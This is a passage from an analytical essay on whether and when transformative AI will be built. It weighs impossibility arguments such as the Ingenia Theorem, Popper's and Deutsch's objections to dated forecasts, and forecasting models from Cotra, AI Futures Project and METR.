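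It's also unclear why a machine would need a model of a human being. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander similarly told Chalmers that we would need complete knowledge of ourselves to design something more intelligent than we are. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a very different route from the one that produced us. Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully, but they insist that such models are partial and that nobody can model the *total* behaviour of the human mind. However, transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense requires only enough partial abilities to do most of the work.

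Landgrebe and Smith say that adequate models "are not and will not become achievable". If the obstacle lies in the nature of mathematics, centuries of further research would not help. But much of their case rests on what the mathematics available to science can do, and calculus is less than 400 years old. They need a separate argument to show that all future methods will fail too.

### A proof about learning from data

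Human-level machines may be possible in principle but infeasible to build in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so that some program capable of it exists. They claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is computationally intractable.

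They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people might display in them. Her data contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. Her program must fit within some size limit, but she can buy more memory.

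The standard for success is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the smaller set that a human might display in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a program that chooses at random is right 1 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

In words, *A* must pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Here *n* is the length in bits of a situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her probability of success must meet the same kind of lower limit.

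The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. You receive samples of bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. You are promised that one of these is true.

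If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. You would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one clearly beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, you could be fairly sure that there wasn't one. An efficient solution would contradict Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method for her task can exist. They call this the Ingenia Theorem.

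More precisely, they show that the task is *NP-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

If the theorem applied to real AI research, even a very long wait would help little. Suppose, for illustration, that the work doubles with each extra bit needed to describe a situation. A 40-character sentence takes 320 bits in a standard encoding, so the work would take about 10⁹⁶ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits, or two and a half characters, in the same time.

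van Rooij and colleagues limit their prediction to the "next few decades or so", which seems oddly modest, since nothing in the proof expires after that. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported the stronger conclusion that there will never be enough computing power, and that van Rooij considers human-level AGI "impossible".

The theorem may not be about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* first means the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be *any* distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already accepted, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones to learn.

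Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by applying the same proof to image recognition instead of human behaviour. The proof would show that no computer can efficiently learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even show that no computer can efficiently learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Real data have structure that makes learning easier. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have patterns that certain networks exploit. The built-in features that let a learning method exploit such structure are called *inductive biases*. A method with the right ones can succeed on a particular problem even though no method succeeds on all problems.

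This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than the real one. She has better data than anyone, but her method has to work on every distribution, while a real engineer needs a method that works only on the distribution we actually have.

The proof might be repaired if some human behaviour really is unlearnable. For example, people can follow complicated procedures by hand, including ones designed to be almost impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy gives several reasons to doubt this repair. People have limited memory and usually write down their intermediate steps, which would make the learning problem easier if the training data included them. The data might also contain computer code for the same procedures. And some unlearnable behaviour is uninteresting. For example, neither a machine nor a human could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts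 with a secret random key.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) draws the same distinction about an older theorem. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network of only three artificial neurons can correctly classify a given set of examples. The result concerns the worst case, and it does not mean that every network people want to train is hard to train. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of adjustable weights.

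Language models predict what people will write far better than chance, which is awkward for van Rooij and colleagues too. They reply that AI can look impressively human in loose tests and still be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that its performance cannot scale up to situations of real complexity. This is coherent, but it assumes that human behaviour is a hard case, which the proof leaves open.

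The theorem also covers only one route to human-level machines, because Dr. Ingenia has data about people's behaviour but not their brains. Brain emulation would use information about the brain's structure, so even a repaired proof would not exclude it. A machine also does not have to behave like a human to design a better battery.

Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and he allows that we may never discover the inductive biases needed to train it. In that case, human-level AI would be possible, and perhaps even affordable, but people would never build it.

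### Possible, but never reached

The best-known evidence that discoveries are getting harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. It documents a decline in research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces, in computer chips, agriculture and cancer research, among other fields. Fisher and Severini's figure that research productivity halves every 13 years comes from this paper.

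At that rate, keeping progress steady for 130 years would take about 1,000 times as much research as today. Doing so for 300 years would take nearly nine million times as much, more than human researchers could supply.

Whether this means human-level AI will never be built depends on why research productivity falls. If productivity halves every 13 years no matter what happens, and research effort stays constant, all future progress would add up to less than 19 years' worth at the present pace. Researchers would achieve almost nothing more in 10,000 years than in 200. If human-level AI required 30 years of progress at the present pace, it would never be built.

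But if ideas get harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, difficulty rises more slowly when progress slows. Suppose human-level AI is ten steps away, the first step takes one year, and each step takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth step takes 512 years, and the project finishes after 1,023. This explanation seems more natural than one in which ideas get harder simply as time passes, since it's hard to see why ideas would become scarcer in years when nobody found any.

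Fisher and Severini call the three results of their race between innovations and bottlenecks the *singularity*, *steady-state* and *stagnation* worlds. Even in the stagnation world, people can reach a goal a finite number of steps away, provided they keep going and no single step is impossible. The worlds also need not be permanent, and history might alternate between them.

Slow innovation in one industry can hold back every industry that depends on it. AI systems that learn from records of human behaviour may only copy what people already do, and systems that learn mostly from other systems' output may get worse. Fisher and Severini allow that some of these limits may apply only to particular methods, and a thousand years leaves a lot of time to try others.

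A permanent stop is different because there may be nobody left to try building AI. Chalmers says he cannot exclude a global war or nanotechnological accident that ends technological progress before AI arrives. In response to his paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe us out first. Extinction, or a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds, would prevent humans from ever building AI, while a collapse followed by recovery would only delay it.

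People might also choose not to build human-level AI, from lack of interest or because of a ban. Lack of interest needs no enforcement and can last a long time. Nobody walked on the Moon for more than half a century after 1972, though people knew how to get there. But as long as human-level AI promises money or military power, someone will probably want it. Every generation can also reconsider, and a single change of mind could be enough for it to be built.

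A ban has to work everywhere, for as long as anyone has the means to build such a machine. The longer that is, the more likely somebody is to break it, though this risk grows more slowly if the yearly chance of a breach keeps falling, as it might under the kind of world government Bostrom describes.

### Which obstacles would outlast the wait

Pointing to a long future is a good reply to people who say human-level machines will never be built because the work is slow, expensive or beyond present methods. It largely answers the argument from declining research productivity, if discoveries get harder only as researchers make more of them. It also challenges Landgrebe and Smith's argument, to the extent that they rely on the limits of today's mathematics.

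A long future is no reason to reject the arguments of Lucas, Penrose, or van Rooij and colleagues, or the view that the mind is partly immaterial. If any of them had shown that no machine could reach human level, having more time would not help. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and they mostly fail as reasons to expect that transformative AI will never arrive. Someone who found them more persuasive would use a lower figure than the earlier illustration's 90 per cent for the probability that people are capable of building a human-level machine.

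Extinction, irreversible collapse and a lasting refusal to build affect the other number, the 80 per cent chance that people keep going for as long as it takes. None of them depends on a limit to what machines can do, so even a proof that human-level AI is possible would not rule them out.

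## The case that a long future supports no dated forecast

Even if nothing permanently prevents people from building transformative AI, it may be impossible to say when they will. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose target was Marxism. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can predict the course of history by discovering its laws or trends. He thought logic alone could refute it.

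### Popper's argument

Popper outlines the refutation in his preface, which Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes and defends. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
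4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because its main aim is unattainable.

The first step is hard to deny, and Popper notes that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept it. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper defends briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1850 would already have had the theory, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

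Karl Popper also gave a longer proof in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to Alan Turing. Roughly, a machine built to predict exactly what results it will produce tomorrow would first have to do all of tomorrow's calculations, so its answer would come too late to be a prediction.

Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible, since economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. They might predict, for example, that landlords will build fewer flats if a city caps rents far below the market level. His argument applies only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the predicted event. We can predict the next eclipse without foreseeing any discoveries. But the arrival of transformative AI depends on people learning how to build it, so his argument applies to forecasts of its date about as strongly as to any forecast.

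### Possible, but waiting for an idea

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, accepts Popper's argument and is also sure that AGI is possible. He argued for that possibility in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shorter version. His argument relies on the universality of computation, the principle about simulating physical systems that Landgrebe and Smith dismissed as an unproven conjecture. Deutsch thinks that this principle follows from the known laws of physics, and that some program must therefore be able to do what a brain does.

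We can know that such a program exists without knowing how to write it. Deutsch claimed in 2012 that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been, and he blamed bad philosophy rather than slow computers. He thinks people are special because they can create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that nobody understands this process well enough to program it.

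Deutsch even argues that the missing piece is small. Humans can create explanations and other apes can't, so the information needed to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that we lack only a single idea, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

A long future doesn't help us predict when transformative AI will arrive. A railway company that needs another 100 miles of track can estimate fairly well when it will finish, but a research field that needs one more idea, of a kind nobody can yet describe, might finish next month or in 400 years.

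Deutsch distinguishes *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from *prophecy*, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He illustrated this with energy in an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. If a magician had told the forecaster that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. They would have been wrong, because they could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

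By this standard, any claim that people will solve a problem "within X years" is prophecy. Deutsch applies this standard to himself. When Walker reminded him that his book *The Beginning of Infinity* seems to say that humans will achieve immortality within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had put it as a prediction, he was wrong. He could defend only the claim that nothing in known biology makes death from ageing unavoidable.

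He also told Walker that a static society is predictable for as long as it survives, because little changes, whereas the future of a society that keeps making discoveries is opaque if it survives. The case for eventual AI assumes that research will continue for centuries, but that research makes those centuries hard to foresee, so it is difficult to derive a date for AI from a long future.

In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of the same book, Deutsch retells an old story about a prisoner who escapes execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner explains to a fellow prisoner that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch thinks the prisoner is right to be hopeful, because he may think of a way out that he cannot imagine today. More time gives him more chances to escape, but no basis for predicting which day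 he will be free.

Deutsch's other example in that chapter supports his argument less well. When President Kennedy defended the plan for a moon landing in 1962, the rocket still needed metal alloys that nobody had invented. Deutsch says that people could rationally expect success without estimating its probability, since the outcome depended on unknown solutions to unknown problems. But Kennedy also set a deadline of the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in 1969. The deadline was a goal rather than a forecast, and the engineers may have met it by luck. Still, they evidently had some idea of how long it would take to learn what they did not yet know. They could explain how a rocket would reach the Moon, even though they lacked many of the parts. Deutsch would say that AI researchers have no comparable explanation of how to produce a mind.

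Deutsch sometimes seems to claim more than his own rule allows. According to the summary of Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, AGI is "inevitable but very hard", with no sign that it is imminent. The universality of computation shows at most that AGI is possible. It is inevitable only if people will keep looking for the missing idea and will want to use it once they have it. That depends on politics and morality, and Deutsch told Walker that we can't foresee the growth of moral and political knowledge either. So if Popper's argument rules out forecasting AGI by 2045, it also rules out a confident forecast that AGI will arrive some day.

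### Foreseeing an achievement without the method

One reply to Popper is that his second step is true only because of how he defines his terms. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells students they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Similarly, Popper shows that we don't have the knowledge we lack, but not that nobody can correctly predict what people will come to accept as knowledge.

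The same article mentions, without relying on it, that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television although they had no idea how to make a television set. Masrani accepts a similar distinction. In an online exchange about his work, he said that predicting that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity is very different from describing the theory they will find. "Someone will build AGI" is like the first prediction, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how AGI will work.

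This is a good reply, but it supports the claim that transformative AI will eventually arrive more than it supports any particular date. Physicists have expected a unified theory for decades, but they have never been able to work out from that expectation when it will come. The arrival of television became easier to date once inventors could transmit crude moving pictures, as John Logie Baird did in London in 1926, because most of the remaining work was improvement. Whether a forecaster can predict when an invention will arrive seems to depend on how much of the necessary knowledge is already available, which differs between inventions and can't be settled by logic.

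Mises Wire concedes that unanticipated discoveries have shaped the past and will probably shape the future. That makes Popper's second step a reasonable generalization from experience, which, unlike a proof, allows exceptions.

### Laws and trends

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different objection to Masrani's use of Popper against *longtermism*, the view that influencing the far future is among the most important things we can do. Daniel noted that astronomers and climate scientists make long-range predictions, and asked why people who worry about AI can't do the same. Climate policy also depends on things that Popper's argument would make unpredictable, such as the future of batteries and nuclear fusion, but nobody concludes that we should ignore climate change. Daniel thought that forecasting misaligned transformative AI (AI whose aims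 conflict with ours) may be harder than forecasting the climate of 2100, but that the difference is one of degree.

Daniel added that climate scientists and AI forecasters can both make conditional predictions. A climate scientist can say how hot the Earth will get if emissions continue at a given rate. An AI forecaster can say what a computer as powerful as a brain will cost in a given year if computing keeps getting cheaper at the present rate. These seem to be the kind of prediction that Popper exempted.

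Masrani answers that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because they rely on laws rather than trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because laws hold everywhere and always, but a trend can stop at any time. For example, a child who grows quickly in her first two years will not keep growing at that rate until she is fifty. Popper called confusing trends with laws the central mistake of historicism.

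The historian Henry Adams made this mistake. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal production was doubling. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

But Masrani's distinction does not separate the two cases as neatly as he suggests. The physics of greenhouse gases determines how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but a forecast of the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much people will emit, which no law of physics determines. In an appendix, Masrani himself draws on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* to argue that many climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead are close to meaningless. If so, long-range climate and AI forecasts have similar weaknesses, as Daniel argued.

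Masrani objects to extrapolation only when it runs arbitrarily far into the future. A trend that has held for forty years might well hold for another five, and a forecaster can allow for the chance that it won't, but nobody should expect it to hold for a thousand. Forecasts based on trends are least bad in the first few years, so the long future adds almost nothing to a dated forecast of this kind.

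Some of Popper's critics look for something between a universal law and a bare trend. *An Apologia for Theoretical History* (1997), an article in *History and Theory*, argues that historians can search for "middle-range" laws and for the limits within which they hold. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) also holds that Popper's critique goes too far, and considers how to study the long-range future in a way that evidence could refute. For example, a forecast that chips will double in efficiency every three years until 2035 could be shown false by 2035. But it implies nothing about AGI without a further claim about how much efficiency AGI requires, and that claim is much harder to test in advance.

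### Whether scaling needs a new idea

Deutsch's argument depends heavily on the claim that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. Many AI researchers have made progress by *scaling*, which means training similar systems with more computing power and data. If scaling were enough, the arrival date of AGI would depend mainly on money, chips and electricity, which companies plan years ahead.

Deutsch thinks scaling is the wrong approach. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) uses chess programs as an example. Since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved them by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI, by contrast, could decide that winning was boring, or invent a different game. Since no fixed test can show whether such a mind has produced the right output, Deutsch concludes that programmers will have to give up defining a testable objective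 and training a program to meet it. Developers train language models in much this way, by rewarding them for predicting text and then for giving answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to language models. It argues that they only remix what people have already written, and so compares the hope that a mind will emerge from scaling to the old belief that maggots arise from meat. The claim about remixing is empirical, and new results could refute it.

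Deutsch's account of human evolution gives some reason to doubt his conclusion. In the 2019 essay, he argues that the ability to innovate gave our ancestors almost no evolutionary advantage, because for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone innovated. Accurately copying their elders' complicated behaviour helped them survive. They could do this only by guessing what the behaviour was for, and the same capacity later gave us science. On this account, selection for imitation produced creative thinkers as a by-product. Training a machine to imitate people might conceivably do the same.

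Deutsch denies that present systems imitate with understanding, and evolution had far more time than any company has. But he also discusses trying to evolve an AGI from a population of ape-like programs. He objects that success would involve terrible suffering, not that the experiment couldn't work. If it worked, people would have built an AGI before anyone had the great idea.

Deutsch has since accepted an example of evidence that would change his mind. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If the model's makers had used roughly today's methods on a larger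 scale, it would also be good evidence that they hadn't needed a philosophical breakthrough.

Transformative AI may not require what Deutsch calls AGI, a person with its own purposes and the ability to disobey. Karnofsky's jobs criterion doesn't require those traits. His criterion about scientific work comes much closer to what Deutsch means by creating explanations. A forecaster could reasonably feel more able to predict when AI will meet the jobs criterion than when it will meet the scientific one.

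### Stopping at ten years

A more modest case against distant dates relies on experience rather than proof. Margaret Boden distrusts long-range prediction and prefers to discuss the questions raised by systems that exist or soon will. How justified she is depends largely on how accurate long-range forecasts have been.

A forecaster who stays close to the present can draw on existing evidence. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise the productivity of the American economy by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. He combined the share of work tasks that AI could profitably affect in that time with the average saving on each, and he could base both numbers on studies of existing tools. To make the same estimate for a century, he would have had to guess what tools people would have.

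Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought such large advances were unlikely within the ten years his estimate covers. This is reasonable in a short-term estimate, but it excludes the main way Karnofsky thought AI might become transformative. So Acemoglu's figure is weak evidence about 2050. It is also a dated forecast, since it relies on a claim about when these advances will happen.

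Ten years is a practical limit that doesn't follow from Popper's argument. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities less than seven years later. Taken strictly, Popper's claim that nobody can anticipate what we shall know only tomorrow would rule out forecasting even next year. Yet people often forecast a year ahead quite well, because most years bring no discovery that upsets the forecast. The chance of such a discovery builds up over time, which is a better reason than Popper's for trusting a ten-year forecast more than a hundred-year one.

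### Certainty or probability

Popper's argument, taken by itself, counts against forecasts made with certainty, such as Kurzweil's or Marx's, but it does not rule out probabilities. You can give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads without knowing how it will land. In the same way, a person can give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 without having any of the knowledge needed to build it.

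Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes Deutsch as writing that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge will significantly affect it. People in 1900, for example, could not assign any probability to nuclear power, even a low one, because they hadn't thought of it.

Deutsch accepts some probabilities about the future. He told Walker that we can calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because we understand how asteroids move, but that we can't do this for objects from other parts of the galaxy. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Probability began as a theory of cards and dice. Deutsch thinks it works only where we can explain the process that generates the outcomes, and no known process produces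 great ideas at a fixed rate.

The usual answer is that a probability can also express how unsure a person is, even when no random process is involved. Deutsch rejects this use and says that we should act on our best explanation, not on what might be true. But people sensibly prepare for things that might be true. A government deciding whether to build a power station that will run for forty years has to judge how likely the economy is to be transformed in that time, even if no minister writes down a number.

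AGI also differs from nuclear power in 1900 because people have already thought of it. Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. If he means that nobody can know it, then nobody can know that we *won't* have AGI in the next 50 years either, since that is also a prediction about what people will discover. As an example of how such predictions can fail, Zender cites the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that the chance of new discoveries ever overturning the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Quantum mechanics and relativity overturned them a few years later.

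Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that scaling is enough for AGI and, if it is, an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2045. Together these give a 24 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 through scaling alone. If scaling isn't enough, AGI requires an unknown idea, and the forecaster agrees with Deutsch that nobody can say how likely this idea is to turn up by then, so the chance in that case could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall probability of AGI by 2045 is then between 24 and 94 per cent. That range is very wide, but it is still a dated forecast, and it rules out treating AGI by 2045 as a remote possibility. For someone certain that scaling can never be enough, the range is 0 to 100 per cent.

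## The case that dates can be forecast as probabilities

Most people who publish dated forecasts of AGI agree with Deutsch that nobody knows how to build it yet. They think this is a reason to spread a forecast over many years, but not to withhold one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, describes a mathematical model of AI progress. The small forecasting group that built it says only some of its numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, says a model this detailed is worth using only after you have asked simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible at all.

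To make most of these forecasts, the forecaster picks a measurable quantity that has been growing steadily, decides how much of it AGI would require, and calculates when the trend will reach that amount. The crudest version uses money. According to AI Futures Project, the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and this figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031.

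The group gives this calculation only a little weight. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, and nobody knows what level of revenue would show that AGI had arrived. Better methods try to find a more reliable trend or threshold.

### Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve

In about 2000, Kurzweil predicted AGI for the late 2020s by estimating when computers would perform as many operations per second as a human brain. His date for the singularity, the mid-2040s, depends on the same kind of growth in computing power continuing for longer.

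Kurzweil agrees with critics that no individual technology grows exponentially forever, but he thinks a series of technologies can keep growing exponentially. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. By the time it levels off, a successor has taken over and grows faster, as transistors did after vacuum tubes.

Modis thinks that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, and that the series will too. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Someone who wants a date needs to know how long that will take, and early data can't settle it.

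Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. After five years it will have reached 31 if its ceiling is 1,000, and 32 if its ceiling is 10,000 or it has no ceiling. Any real measurement would be too noisy to show the difference. After ten years it will have reached 506 with the lower ceiling, 929 with the higher one and 1,024 with none. After only five years, a forecaster would have to guess whether the quantity would ever reach 5,000.

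Ceilings can be hard to estimate even late in a technology's spread. Modis had several years of data when he set a ceiling of 72 per cent for internet use, a figure he described as notional rather than scientific. American use has gone well past it, presumably in part because smartphones arrived after he fitted his curve and brought people online who had never wanted a computer. Kurzweil's theory leads us to expect successors like the smartphone. But this example doesn't show that he is right about technology as a whole, since internet use can't grow past 100 per cent.

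A sensible forecaster extends a trend for a limited time and allows for the chance that it will change. Kurzweil doesn't do this when he gives a single date in the 2040s.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared computers with the brain much more carefully than earlier forecasters had. They had asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to *train* a system comparable to a brain, which is usually far more than it takes to run one.

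Her method has roughly four steps:

1. Estimate the computation needed for training, using comparisons with biology. Since nobody knows the answer, spread the probability over a very wide range.
2. Forecast how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year, given the price of chips and how much companies will spend.
3. Allow for better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. The combined measure is called *effective compute*.
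4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that companies could meet by then.

In a simplified example, a forecaster thinks AGI requires either a hundred, ten thousand, a million or a hundred million times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, and considers these four possibilities equally likely. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, companies will meet the four requirements after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years. The forecaster should therefore give AGI a 25 per cent chance of being possible within 4 years and a 50 per cent chance within 8. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, all these waiting times halve.

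The forecaster in this example is unsure of the requirement by a factor of a million, yet the possible dates span only 12 years because exponential growth covers that range quickly. This is a good reason to think that a forecaster can say something useful about when AGI will arrive without knowing roughly what it requires.

It is a weaker answer to Deutsch, who denies that any amount of computation would be enough without a new idea. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that the step from brain-sized computation to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". The forecaster can allow for this by assigning a probability to the possibility that computation alone will never be enough. If that probability is 40 per cent, the chance of getting AGI this way within 8 years falls from 50 per cent to 30, and it never rises above 60. But the method gives no way to choose that probability.

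Cotra's report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. Since 2020 the inputs have grown faster than she assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that training computation for the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that algorithms have improved faster than expected. In 2022 Cotra revised her own median to about 2040.

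The same thing happened to a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. He kept the comparison with the brain but added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up the rest of it. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computation and algorithms.

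These revisions are evidence about the trend in computation, but very weak evidence about the threshold for AGI. If companies build data centres faster than expected, they will reach any given amount of computation sooner, but that amount is no more likely to be enough for AGI. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs still differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on which of its activities you count.

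The trend can't continue for very long either. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at between $100 million and $1 billion. If that cost started at $1 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $59 trillion after ten years, around half of the world's annual output. So growth in effective compute should slow at some point, and if AGI has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year should fall. This is partly why forecasts of this kind put a lot of their probability on the next decade or so.

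### From task horizons to an automated coder

AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, thinks forecasters now have a better basis than the brain for setting the threshold. They can estimate how far the abilities of current AI systems are from those AGI would need. The group uses METR's task horizon for this and regards it as the best benchmark available, though it accepts that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks only roughly represent ability at real work.

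The model's first milestone is the *automated coder*. This is an AI so good that a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To date it, the group does the following:

1. It extends the trend in METR's task horizons.
2. It chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder.
3. It estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to reach that horizon, and when companies will have it. Shortages of chips, money, energy or researchers would slow this down. AI systems that help with AI research would speed it up.
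4. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and counts how often the automated coder has arrived by each year.

A rough calculation suggests that the forecast date depends more on how fast the time horizon of AI systems doubles than on the exact horizon required. Suppose that AI systems can reliably do tasks that take a person two hours, and that an automated coder must reliably do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The horizon must then grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. That is 40 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or 55 months if it doubles every 5.5 months. At the faster rate, raising the requirement from one year of work to three adds only about six months.

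Kokotajlo changed both these assumptions in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its measurements and newer models continued the fast trend. He also lowered the required task horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This horizon is stricter than the standard one, since the AI must succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, who settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median by a similar amount, to mid-2030. In its next update, later in 2026, AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines.

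The most important assumption is the shape of the curve. On a simple exponential curve, every doubling of the task horizon takes equally long. The group thinks doublings may get easier, because AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, making the task horizon infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so the real curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential.

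In the rough calculation, if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of the 40 they would take at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer, ten doublings take 64 months. Two or three doublings of noisy data are too few to distinguish these curves.

The full model has the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises it for being extremely sensitive to this one number, which could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. This date is reasonably close to the group's, but it is for a different milestone, and both models rely heavily on the assumption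 that recent progress will continue, so their agreement only modestly supports either.

The argument that the curve will bend upward uses a claim about what will happen eventually to help date what will happen soon. It assumes that AI will someday outperform people on tasks of every length, so someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the argument. Even someone who is sure of the assumption can't tell from the argument whether the bend will come next year or in 2090. The assumption therefore has some effect on a dated forecast, but the forecaster still has to guess how much.

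The group has also changed its dates considerably for reasons that had little to do with events. When it replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. It attributed most of this change to better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence. By comparison, several months of unexpectedly fast progress changed its dates by about a year and a half.

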